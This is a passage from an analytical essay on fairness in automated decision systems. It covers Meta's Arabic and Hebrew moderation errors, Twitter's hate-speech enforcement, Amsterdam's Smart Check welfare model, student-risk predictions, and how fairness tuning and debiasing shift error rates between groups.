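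BSR found that Meta wrongly removed posts and missed violations in both Arabic and Hebrew, but wrongly removed more Arabic content per user and missed more violating content in Hebrew. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, so its software was much more likely to flag Arabic posts before anyone reported them. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis, and on peak days moderators faced up to ten times the usual number of cases.

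The Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic than on other dialects. Palestinian Arabic is less common, and the classifiers learned from the decisions of human reviewers, some of whom lacked the language skills or cultural knowledge to judge it. Researchers have proposed the same explanation for false flags on African American English.

Some of the harm came from Meta's rules rather than its classifiers. Its policy on dangerous organisations, which partly follows US terrorism law, made no exception for praising a banned group's work as a government. Hamas governed Gaza, so Palestinians could break this rule in ordinary political discussion, and the penalties were unusually severe. In another case, a contractor copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, and Meta then hid #AlAqsa from search results, although people were using it to post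 about the al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

BSR published no error rates. It considered Meta's data too weak for detailed disclosure, and nobody knew how much content from Israel or Palestine broke the rules. It compared wrongful removals per user, which is different from comparing false-positive rates. Suppose 1,000 Arabic speakers write 2,000 harmless posts about the crisis, 1,000 Hebrew speakers write 1,000, and Meta removes 5 percent of each group's posts. The Arabic speakers lose 100 posts and the Hebrew speakers lose 50, although the false-positive rates are the same. The finding that Palestinians lost more legitimate posts is still important, but it doesn't show by itself that the software was less accurate in Arabic.

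### Two languages, one group of people

Meta wrongly removed more posts in Arabic and missed more violations in Hebrew. These results look more like a double failure for Palestinians than a trade-off between languages. Palestinians mostly write in Arabic, so they lost more of their own posts, and some of the people threatening them write in Hebrew. A Palestinian could therefore lose a harmless post about an eviction while a Hebrew post calling for violence against Palestinians stayed up.

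An audit of Arabic posts alone would miss the threats in Hebrew that stay up. Raising the removal threshold for Arabic posts would restore some that were wrongly removed, but it would not address those threats.

The evidence that Meta under-protected Palestinians is weaker than the evidence that it over-flagged them. BSR found hate speech and incitement against Palestinians and Arab Israelis on Meta's platforms, and it listed freedom from incitement and bodily security among the rights affected. But Meta didn't record which group a hateful post attacked, so nobody could count how many of the Hebrew posts it missed were aimed at Palestinians. Meta also missed violations that harmed Israelis, including Arabic posts inciting violence against them, and it wrongly removed some Israelis' posts. To show that Palestinians were less well protected than Israelis, an auditor would need to know what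 share of the threats against each group stayed up, in any language.

BSR found unintentional bias at Meta, meaning that neutral-looking policies and practices had worse effects on Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. It found no intentional bias, either at the company as a whole or among individual employees.

### What Meta changed

The review made 21 recommendations. Meta (2022) promised to carry out ten in full and four in part, said it was assessing six, and declined to fund public research on how counterterrorism law should apply to platforms. It had already launched a Hebrew classifier, put its own specialists in charge of blocked keywords, and begun experimenting with software to identify Arabic dialects so that posts could reach suitable reviewers. It said that none of this was an admission that the findings were correct.

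In *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact*, Miranda Sissons, Meta's director of human rights, summarised the concerns as missed incitement against Israelis and Jews, and unintended effects on Palestinian and Arab communities, mainly on their freedom of expression. She doesn't mention missed incitement against Palestinians, so a reader who saw only her summary would think that one group had been over-moderated and the other under-protected.

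By September 2023, Meta had told the Oversight Board that the Hebrew classifier was working, according to a critical article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. But soon after Hamas's attack on 7 October, the article says, Meta acknowledged internally that it had not been using the classifier on Instagram comments, because it had too little data.

Meta made its filters stricter. Normally it hid a comment only when its software was 80 percent certain that the comment broke the rules. In a December 2023 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Meta had lowered this threshold to 40 percent across much of the Middle East, then to 25 percent for comments by users in the Palestinian territories. The Middle East Institute lists Israel among the places with the 40 percent threshold, and says Meta acted after hateful comments from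 Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories increased. Meta had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December, according to an Oversight Board decision in the legal database CYRILLA.

If those scores were calibrated, a comment scoring exactly 25 percent would be harmless three times out of four, compared with one time in five at 80 percent. The lower threshold protected people who received comments *from* the Palestinian territories, but Meta reportedly lacked a usable classifier for hostile Hebrew comments aimed at Palestinians. The people whose comments drew most of the extra false flags may therefore have received little of the extra protection.

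Later reports suggest that Meta still measured Arabic and Hebrew differently. The New Arab's *Documents reveal Meta’s bias in moderating Arabic content over Hebrew* (2024) describes internal documents that a former employee shared with the *Guardian*. Another summary of the *Guardian*'s article, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, says Meta had no "policy precision" measure for Hebrew. Meta replied that it checked accuracy in Hebrew in several other ways, including with Hebrew-speaking auditors. The documents also showed that Meta's rules banned calls to boycott Jewish or Muslim shops but allowed "boycott Arab stores". Moderators who left that phrase up would be following the rules, so even a perfect audit of their errors wouldn't count it as a miss.

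Meta relaxed one rule that had caused many removals, its rule on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr". Posts containing the word can now stay up unless they break another rule. Meyer (2024) reported the change that July in *Meta reverses policy on a controversial Arabic term*.

### Fewer automated removals from 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced a much broader change. It would still search automatically for illegal and highly harmful content, but would generally wait for a user to report less serious violations before acting on them. It also raised its classifiers' thresholds and switched off systems that made too many mistakes.

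Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that, excluding large spam attacks, one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, and that mistakes in the US fell by half over the following months. Bullying on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07 percent of content to 0.07–0.08 percent, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals for hateful conduct across Facebook and Instagram fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later.

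For users overall, this looks like a good trade, with many fewer wrongful removals and slightly more harmful content. But Meta's summary doesn't break the results down by language or group. The digital rights group SMEX points out that user reports are inconsistent and generally less reliable than automated checks, and it worries especially about abuse aimed at LGBTQIA+ people. A small average increase in harmful content could mean much more abuse for the few people who receive most of it.

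LGBTQ+ users may have experienced both failures, though perhaps not at the same time. In January 2025 EFF, an American digital rights group, cited reports that Meta's mistakes had included heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. EFF also criticised new rules that allowed more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. If the January changes reduced the censorship while the new rules exposed these users to more abuse, one harm replaced the other. Meta's figures can't show whether this happened, because an insult no longer counts as violating content once the rules permit it.

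### Posts that Facebook deleted

Before the review, leaked documents had already suggested that Facebook made many mistakes in Arabic. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story based on documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen, reports that moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content "77 percent of the time". The story doesn't give the denominator. The figure probably means that 77 percent of the terrorism flags in some sample were wrong, because a false-positive rate that high would mean Facebook was flagging three quarters of ordinary Arabic posts, which is implausible.

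According to the same documents, nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed were mistakes. People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, so the rate for all removals was probably lower. The documents are good evidence that Facebook knew it had a serious problem in Arabic, but neither figure can be compared with a rate for Hebrew or English.

For *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen asked Arab Facebook users, starting on 23 May 2021, to submit posts that the company had deleted. Of the 588 responses, 448 contained enough detail to study. Ten Arab annotators then judged each post against a translated summary of Facebook's rules, without knowing that the posts came from Facebook or had been removed. The researchers rejected annotators who failed a test on 50 clear-cut posts.

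In 59.4 percent of these judgments, the annotator found no violation. For 53 percent of the posts, at least seven of the ten annotators agreed that there was none, and for 33 percent at least seven agreed that there was one. In 71 percent of judgments, annotators said that in their own opinion the post should stay up.

The annotators largely agreed with Facebook about hate speech, including hatred of Jews and Israelis, but disagreed mainly about posts supporting Palestinians or armed resistance. One deleted post was a prayer for Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. Magdy and colleagues suggest that Arab readers saw the prayer as common decency, while Facebook treated it as praise for a terrorist. Removing the post may have been correct under Facebook's rules at the time. The dispute in such cases is over the rule, so the 59.4 percent figure isn't the error rate of Facebook's software.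 A more accurate classifier would only enforce the same rule more consistently.

The sample has other problems. One of the researchers recruited people through his own Facebook account, which had about 10,000 followers, and 93 percent of those who sent in posts considered Facebook "highly biased". Some 44 percent were in Egypt and only 4 percent in Palestine. About two thirds had appealed, but only 16 people had succeeded, a far lower share than the leaked documents suggest. The form asked for deleted posts, so people whose posts Facebook had restored may have had nothing to submit. The sample also included no Hebrew posts for comparison and no examples of abuse that Facebook had left up.

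The annotators had no stake in the removals and examined the actual posts, so their judgments are still better evidence than the complaints alone. A matching study of deleted Hebrew posts, mixed with some posts that stayed up, would show whether Facebook misjudged Arabic posts more often than Hebrew ones.

### Most hateful posts stay up in every language tested

A claim that a platform fails to protect one group needs a comparison with other groups, because the platform may protect everyone badly. A *Washington Post* investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) found that Facebook's own researchers believed it removed less than 5 percent of all hate speech. Mark Zuckerberg had told Congress that the company removed 94 percent of the hate speech it *found*.

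The best independent measurement is of Twitter. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) began with nearly every public tweet from one day in September 2022, before Elon Musk bought the company. They took a random sample of 30,000 tweets in each of eight languages, and three people labelled each tweet. Five months later, they checked which tweets were gone.

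Of the 706 hateful tweets in these samples, 20.4 percent were no longer available. That is an upper limit on what Twitter removed, because some authors may have deleted their own tweets. Only 8.6 percent disappeared because Twitter had suspended the account. Hateful tweets were 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than comparable non-hateful tweets, a difference that could be due to chance.

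| Language | Hateful tweets | Share of them gone | Suspended, accounts with a hateful tweet | Suspended, other accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 76 | 22% | 12% | 27% |
| English | 58 | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| French | 181 | 20% | 9% | 4% |
| German | 74 | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| Indonesian | 37 | 24% | 17% | 5% |
| Portuguese | 32 | 9% | 3% | 3% |
| Spanish | 97 | 18% | 6% | 2% |
| Turkish | 151 | 23% | 5% | 10% |

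These results weaken the claim that users of some languages are uniquely exposed to hateful tweets. Arabic speakers who saw hateful tweets stay up were right that Twitter wasn't protecting them, but English speakers had much the same experience. In the main test, removal of hateful tweets was not significantly related to language (p = 0.15).

That result doesn't show that language made no difference. With so few hateful tweets, the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 18 to 26 points. Since only about 20 percent of hateful tweets disappeared on average, Twitter could have removed almost none in one language without the test detecting a difference. A version that also accounted for scams and adult content found a difference between languages (p = 0.034), though no single language stood out once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The eight languages did not include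 Hebrew or any language with very few speakers online.

The researchers also simulated how much exposure to hate Twitter's reported moderators could prevent if software put the worst tweets at the front of their queue. English, French and German users would get meaningful protection, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would remain "effectively unmoderated". Arabic would need at least ten times as many moderators as German to reach the same level, because it had more tweets and the software ranked them less well. Language gaps that hardly show now could therefore become large if platforms start to moderate hate seriously.

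Twitter suspended 27 percent of Arabic accounts whose sampled tweets weren't hateful, more than twice the share in English. Many may have been spam or adult accounts, or may have posted hate on another day, so this isn't a false-positive rate. But these suspensions are an obvious place to look for over-flagging, and Tonneau and colleagues have released data that would help.

### What users report

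Audits usually measure removals and missed abuse in different posts by different people, whereas a single user can describe both. The Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh recorded that comments containing the Palestinian flag had been hidden in October 2023, and also recorded widespread incitement against Palestinians that Meta had failed to control. It documented more than 200 cases of alleged censorship in the first three weeks after 7 October. Human Rights Watch (2023) documented wrongful removals of peaceful posts supporting Palestine, and blamed Meta's policies, inconsistent enforcement and excessive reliance on automation. Both organisations campaign on these issues, and people with a grievance are the most likely to contact them, so their cases show that the failures happened but not how common they were.

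Surveys that include people without a complaint are better for comparing groups. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues found in 2021 that conservative, transgender and Black social media users in the US had content or accounts removed more often than other users. Conservatives' removed posts often contained misinformation or hate speech that broke the rules, whereas transgender and Black users more often described losing permitted or borderline posts about their identity or about racism. Two groups can therefore have the same number of removals but very different numbers of mistaken ones. However, the study relied on participants' descriptions of what was removed, and few people describe their own posts as hateful.

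Researchers have tended to ask different people about over-flagging and about the failure to protect users from abuse. In a 2024 study, Heung and colleagues surveyed 50 disabled content creators and interviewed 20 about the abuse they receive, which included comments promoting eugenics and mockery of their need for accessible content. The findings help show what protection would have to cover.

Moderation of posts about racism comes closest to combining over-flagging with under-serving. In a 2024 article in *PNAS*, Lee, Gligorić and colleagues studied real posts from a neighbourhood social network. Both human users and five widely used moderation algorithms disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being targets of racism. In a follow-up experiment, merely seeing such a post suppressed made Black Americans feel less positive about the community and their place in it. Rewording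 the guidelines made people less likely to flag these posts.

Someone whose post about experiencing racism is removed has been mistreated twice, first by whoever was racist and then by the moderators. If the racism happened in a shop or on the street, the platform's only error was removing the post. If the abuse was sent on the same platform and left up, the platform made two errors, because it failed to remove the abuse and then removed the victim's account of it. Researchers could test whether a platform makes both errors by tracking the original abuse as well as the post describing it.

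In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, nearly a third of LGBTQ+ students said that school monitoring software had led to the outing of themselves *or someone they knew*. That wording makes it impossible to calculate a rate, because 30 students who know the same person could all be reporting one incident. Surveys also can't replace testing AI-writing detectors on essays of known origin, because students whose essays are flagged have good reason to deny using AI whether or not they did.

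### How far to trust self-reports

Users often can't tell why their posts are reaching fewer people. In May 2021, many people thought Meta was hiding their posts about Palestine. Some were probably right, since a wrongful strike could reduce an account's reach, and Meta didn't tell users when it made their posts less visible. But BSR also identified an Instagram fault that affected stories worldwide, and temporary limits on all repeatedly reshared posts in the region.

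People also tend to think the removal of their own posts was unjustified. Magdy and colleagues cite a survey of 907 Reddit users whose posts had been removed, in which only 18 percent thought the removal was appropriate and 37 percent didn't understand the reason for it. That survey wasn't about any particular disadvantaged group, so a finding that most Black or Palestinian users object to their removals isn't much evidence of bias without a comparison with other users.

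Interviews can uncover harms that no platform audit would cover. Magdy and colleagues describe interviews by Awwad and Toyama with 19 Palestinian social media users, who were often confused about why platforms had removed their posts. The interviews also revealed that Hamas and the Palestinian Authority watched and intimidated activists online. If these users stop posting, a platform's removal rate may fall even though they have become less free to speak.

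A survey could directly measure the overlap between the two failures by asking every participant whether a platform wrongly removed something they posted in the past year and whether it failed to act when they reported abuse. Suppose 20 percent of a group say yes to the first, 30 percent to the second, and 9 percent to both. The overlap measure H is then 0.09 ÷ (0.20 × 0.30), or 1.5, which suggests that the same people are experiencing both failures.

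However, this could happen simply because some people post more. Suppose half the group are heavy users, of whom 35 percent report a wrongful removal and 50 percent report unanswered abuse. Among the light users, the figures are 5 and 10 percent. If the two experiences are unrelated within each half, 9 percent of the whole group will report both, and H will be 1.5. Researchers would therefore need to ask people how often they post and compare those who post about equally often.

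Memory creates a further bias. People are likely to remember an ignored threat better than a report that a moderator handled quickly, and someone who already distrusts a platform may recall both kinds of failure more readily. Researchers could reduce this bias by asking participants to donate their records, including removed posts, appeals and abuse reports, and having independent annotators judge them. Magdy and colleagues have shown that people will share deleted posts. If participants also shared the abuse they reported and the platform's replies, researchers could check for both kinds of failure in the same person's records.

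## Trials of fairness tuning

When developers adjust a system until one fairness measure is equal across groups, its other errors may fall, rise or shift to other people. Few trials record enough data to show which of these happened. In one of the most careful trials, the city of Amsterdam chose a fairness metric, tuned a welfare model to it and then tested the model on real applications.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

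Caseworkers in Amsterdam review every welfare application and send the suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*. It describes a model trained on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The city deliberately left out gender, nationality and age.

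The city decided to equalise the *false positive share*, which is the proportion of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. The false-positive rate divides the same number by only the people who should not be flagged. Officials reasoned that needless investigations did serious harm, so the same proportion of each group should face them.

Lighthouse Reports obtained the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The miss rates in the last row follow from the other figures.

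| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False positive share (the city's metric) | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False-positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Miss rate | 41% | 56% |

By the city's metric, non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, they were 1.7 times as likely. The metric understated the difference because it counted wrong flags as a share of all applicants in each group, and staff had judged a larger share of non-Dutch applications worth investigating, which left proportionally fewer non-Dutch applicants who could be wrongly flagged. Even if the city had brought that share to exactly 15 percent in both groups, the false-positive rates would still have been about 37 percent for non-Dutch applicants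 and 28 percent for Dutch applicants.

The model missed more cases among Dutch applicants, so this was a trade-off. Misses can also hurt claimants, because if nobody catches an honest mistake on a form, the city may overpay and later demand the money back. Smart Check was partly meant to prevent such debts, and the city projected that it would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

Nationality produced the largest gap in the early tests. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. To correct this, the team retrained the model with more weight on past cases of Western applicants who had needed investigating and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight on the rest. The gap in the city's metric almost disappeared.

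The team did not try to correct other gaps, and some grew. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents already had a higher false-positive rate than other applicants, and that this gap widened after the reweighting. The difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also grew.

The city told residents in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes that claim.

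The live pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications in 2023. The model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the early tests. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but a low threshold doesn't obviously explain why the bias changed direction.

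Chance may explain part of the pilot's gap between women and men. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of 800 men and 12.2 percent of 800 women, a ratio of 1.22. The gap would be about 1.4 times its standard error, and a gap that large happens fairly often when two groups have the same true rate. The pilot was good evidence that the city could not promise equal treatment, but weaker evidence that the model had become biased against women.

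In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the system wasn't discriminating, though he and others wanted about another year to work on it. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers. In the city's own tests, they had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, and nobody had tried to correct their bias.

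Neither the tuning nor the pilot measured whether investigations delayed some groups' payments more than others'. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Adjusting Smart Check could not have helped them, because it only assessed people who applied.

### Predicting which students will struggle

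Amsterdam could retrain its own model, but many public bodies buy one from a vendor and can only adjust its scores. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six such adjustments on a system for predicting which students at an Ontario college would fail to complete their programmes. They built a stand-in for the vendor's model, trained it on real student records, and then adjusted only its scores. The results come from 42,138 students whose records they had set aside for testing.

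A false flag and a missed case can both harm the student, unlike with most fraud scores. A false flag can make a student who is coping feel singled out, and a struggling student who is missed gets no call from an adviser.

In the paper, a "positive" is a prediction of success, so "false positives" are struggling students whom the system missed. The table converts the paper's figures into the share of successful students wrongly flagged, followed by the share of struggling students missed.

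| Version | Domestic | International | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 8% / 44% | 2% / 56% | 3% / 56% | 7% / 41% |
| Modification with bias scores | 8% / 44% | 2% / 55% | 0.2% / 84% | 0.5% / 73% |
| Bias mitigation | 8% / 44% | 1% / 77% | 3% / 56% | 7% / 41% |
| Reject option | 12% / 38% | 2% / 58% | 6% / 50% | 11% / 34% |
| Group-specific thresholds | 37% / 16% | 50% / 9% | 41% / 12% | 37% / 12% |

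The method called modification with bias scores almost closed the gap in false flags between women and men, but only by flagging very few people. The error rates imply that about 3,400 of the 4,842 predictions it changed took a struggling student off the advisers' list. A college that tracked only false flags would see almost no gap between women and men and would miss that both groups had lost most of their support.

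Bias mitigation and the reject option widened an existing gap because the researchers' versions treat the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for them more often. Bias mitigation therefore took another 706 international students off the list, most of whom were struggling. When the researchers set the reject option to favour the group with the lower predicted success rate instead, the gap in that rate between domestic and international students fell from 16.1 to 8.6 points, but the share of struggling domestic students whom the system missed rose from 44 to 50 percent.

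Group-specific thresholds gave the most equal flagging rates but flagged about half of all students. McConvey and colleagues say this equalises harm rather than benefit. That seems slightly harsh, because the adjustment also flagged most of the struggling students the original model had missed. Still, a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students would have about 100 flagged students per adviser in the first weeks of term, too many for an adviser to give most of them much help.

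The same figures appear to show a real double failure for students over 35, compared with those aged 25 to 35. Before adjustment, the model wrongly flagged 3.4 percent of successful students in the older group and 2.1 percent in the younger. It missed 66.8 percent of struggling students in the older group and 62.1 percent in the younger. The rates imply that about 82 percent of each group succeeded, so a difference in base rates can't explain the gaps. Both gaps are probably larger than chance would produce, though the gap in misses is only just large enough. The older group still had higher rates of both errors after each of the six adjustments.

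The comparison group matters, because students under 25 had more false flags than those over 35 but fewer misses. The model is a stand-in for the vendor's, and nobody knows how closely their mistakes match. Its definition of success is also crude. A student who transfers to another college counts as unsuccessful, and one who passed because an adviser stepped in counts as never having needed a flag.

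McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for adjustments that make the numbers on a dashboard converge while the errors that affect people persist or get worse. They don't mean that anyone is deliberately deceiving students. A college that can change only the scores has few other options.

### One model, two constraints

The same tuning method can look like a success or a failure depending on the metric. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) reports eight evaluations of Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, a widely available tool that sets thresholds by group. The evaluations ranged from criminal justice to farm loans, although two used the same law school data. Narla ran the tool once to equalise the share of positive predictions (demographic parity) and once to equalise both error rates (equalised odds).

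In tests of one type of model on students' mathematics results, the equalised-odds constraint cut the gap it targeted by 64 percent, while the demographic-parity constraint cut its own gap by only 9 percent. Another model, tested on medical survey data, showed the reverse, with demographic parity cutting its gap by 81 percent and equalised odds by 12 percent.

The mathematics result is also fragile because the dataset has only 395 students. If Narla tested on a fifth of them, as in the larger datasets, the test set had around 40 students of each sex. The gap fell by 9 percent, from 23.7 to 21.5 points, a change of less than one student in a group of 40.

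Very small groups distorted other results too. One test set of criminal defendants included seven Asian people and one Native American, so a gap between the best and worst groups can depend entirely on that one person. For models that began with large gaps in demographic parity, the tool narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases. When Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 test records, the number rose to 13 of 14.

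In three of the four cases that began with a gap below 5 points, tuning widened the gap. Narla reasonably recommends measuring the gap before trying to fix it, then checking the result on groups that are large enough. It also helps to choose thresholds on data the model wasn't trained on. One model's gap in the mathematics data rose from 23.5 to 36.3 points when the tool set thresholds on the training records, but fell to 0.7 points when Narla used fresh records.

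*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) makes a similar argument using face recognition, but its evidence is much weaker. The study divided people by the first letter of their names, so it can't show bias against any demographic group. It reports that at high thresholds the gap between groups approached zero for false matches and one for false rejections. The first result is expected, because a threshold high enough to reject everyone produces no false matches in any group.

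Some of Alsayed's figures are also inconsistent. One group has a false-match rate of 5 percent, a false-rejection rate of 3 percent and an accuracy of 90 percent. If those two error rates are right, accuracy must be between 95 and 97 percent. The general point that metrics can conflict is sound, but Narla's results support it better.

### Toxicity filters and AAE

Most attempts to remove dialect bias from toxicity filters aim to reduce false flags on AAE. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained two classifiers against each other for this purpose. A shared component turns each tweet into a set of numbers. From these, one classifier predicts whether the tweet is abusive, and the other, the *adversary*, predicts whether it is in AAE. Training adjusts the shared component to make the first prediction more accurate and the second less accurate.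 If this works, the filter can no longer rely on dialect as a sign of abuse.

On a collection of about 100,000 tweets, this lowered the rate at which the filter wrongly flagged AAE tweets as offensive from 20.9 to 17.7 percent. On a smaller collection, the rate rose from 38.3 to 42.6 percent. That increase isn't strong evidence of a failure, because it amounts to about two tweets. Annotators had labelled 97 percent of the AAE tweets in the second test as toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones.

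Xia and colleagues don't give a miss rate for AAE. Neither do the main results of *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), which report the false-positive rate for AAE alongside an overall score for all tweets. An overall score is a poor check on misses in one dialect, since AAE tweets are usually a small part of the data. Two of the three trials with results to compare here report false positives for AAE but not misses.

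Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, report both wrongly flagged and missed tweets. They sorted tweets into normal, spam, abusive and hateful, then tried the alternating method of Xia and colleagues and a related method, gradient negation. The table gives the rate at which the model wrongly applied each label. The rate for "normal" roughly measures missed abuse and hate, although it also includes some spam.

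| Version | AAE: "abusive" | AAE: "hateful" | AAE: "normal" | White-aligned: "abusive" | White-aligned: "hateful" | White-aligned: "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10.7% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 4.9% | 2.3% | 6.5% |
| Alternating | 8.6% | 4.4% | 1.7% | 4.7% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Gradient negation | 8.6% | 3.4% | 1.8% | 5.9% | 3.0% | 3.9% |

Before tuning, the model gave AAE tweets more wrong "abusive" labels than tweets in the other dialect, but it had fewer misses on them. Both methods reduced the wrong "abusive" labels on AAE, but wrong "hateful" labels, a more serious accusation, roughly doubled or tripled. Some of the tweets wrongly labeled "hateful" may have been abusive, so the wrong "abusive" and "hateful" labels can't simply be added together. Misses fell for both dialects.

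The gap between dialects narrowed partly because the model got worse on white-aligned English. Before the adjustment, the model correctly recognised normal tweets 19.9 points less often in AAE than in white-aligned English. Afterwards, the difference was 13.5 or 15.0 points, depending on the method, but the model also wrongly labelled more white-aligned tweets "hateful". Iftimie and Zinn got these reductions by giving both dialects the same mix of labels in training. When they kept the original mix, neither method had much effect on the gap.

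Researchers have a reasonable excuse for leaving out the miss rate, because the labels may be wrong. In the data behind *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021), 94 percent of tweets in African American English (AAE) are labeled toxic, compared with 36 percent of those in standard English. Suppose annotators label 940 of 1,000 AAE tweets toxic but only 600 are. A perfect filter would then appear to miss 340 of the 940, or 36 percent. Leaving out the miss rate avoids that false result, but without it no one can tell whether a gentler filter lets through more abuse.

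### Levelling down in practice

Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell set out the general objection in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). Most group fairness measures capture only the difference between groups, and the easiest way to remove it is often levelling down, which means making results worse for the better-served group. A medical screening tool, for instance, could equalise miss rates by missing more tumours in the group it used to serve well, which does nothing for patients in the other group.

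Narla's results on consumer loans come closest to a measured example. Before the adjustment, the model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, or nearly equal. But the share of borrowers predicted to default rose from under 4 percent to about 40 percent in every income group, although only 20 percent defaulted.

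Before the adjustment, the model flagged fewer than 4 in 100 people, so it wrongly flagged less than 5 percent of the 80 who would repay. After the adjustment, it flagged 40 in 100. Even if those 40 included all 20 people who would default, the other 20 would be reliable borrowers, a quarter of the 80 who would repay. A lender that refused everyone flagged would treat the income groups equally but turn away at least five times as many reliable applicants as before.

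The fairness constraint was only one cause of the extra flagging. Narla's tool also chose thresholds that gave equal weight to catching defaulters and clearing reliable borrowers, whereas the original model used a standard threshold that caught few defaulters. Without a version that changed only the objective, it's impossible to say how much each contributed. The tool also benefited the lender, since the original model must have missed at least 80 percent of defaults.

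Levelling down is therefore a risk, but we can't tell from these trials how often it happens, because Narla mostly reports gaps between groups without each group's error rates. Narrowing a gap doesn't always reduce accuracy much. In the law school data, one model cut its demographic-parity gap by about 96 percent and lost only one percentage point of accuracy, while two others made similar cuts and lost about 15 points.

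If a city will investigate a fixed number of people, moving some mistaken investigations from migrants to others makes the others worse off but helps the migrants. This redistributes the burden rather than levelling down, and Amsterdam had a defensible reason for trying it.

### When one metric may be enough

The strongest argument for a single metric is that people can enforce it. American employment regulators have long used the *four-fifths rule*, which treats a group's selection rate below 80 percent of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. An employer or a court can check the rule with a few counts. A requirement to balance several error rates leaves more room for argument and gives a company more chances to choose the result it likes.

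A single metric also makes sense when one error does most of the harm. A false accusation of fraud can cost a family its income for months, while an overlooked overpayment often costs the state little. In such a system, it's sensible to put false accusations first and spend less effort on equalizing miss rates. The Amsterdam pilot shows how useful a single metric can be. The city had said in advance what it would measure, and it stopped the pilot when the results on that measure were poor.

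The argument holds only if someone has worked out which error does more harm, ideally with the people affected. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which included benefit recipients, objected to the project altogether, partly because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The choice could easily go wrong. In the college example, administrators who worry most about stigma might equalise false flags and never notice that struggling students had disappeared from the advisers' lists. A separate limit on the other error would prevent this with little extra effort, even where one metric decides whether a system passes.

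### Remedies compared

Of the remedies, reporting both error rates for each group takes the least effort and is the easiest to justify. It doesn't improve a system by itself, but without it nobody can tell whether another remedy worked. The double failure among older students became known only because McConvey and colleagues published both rates for every age group.

For systems that produce scores, Borkan and colleagues proposed in 2019 adding a separate AUC for each direction of error. One compares a group's *harmless* messages with everyone else's harmful ones. A low value means the group's harmless messages score too high, which leads to false flags. The other compares the group's *harmful* messages with everyone else's harmless ones, and a low value points to misses.

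Suppose one threshold applies to groups A, B and C from the earlier worked example, and A stands for everyone else. Group B, with the double failure, would score 0.88 and 0.90, both below the system's 0.93 within A. Group C, with the trade-off, would score 0.88 and 0.96, one below that figure and one above it. The single AUC that Hartmann and colleagues published for each group in their audit of commercial moderation services can't distinguish a double failure from a trade-off. These measures still summarise all thresholds, so an auditor also needs the error rates at the threshold in use.

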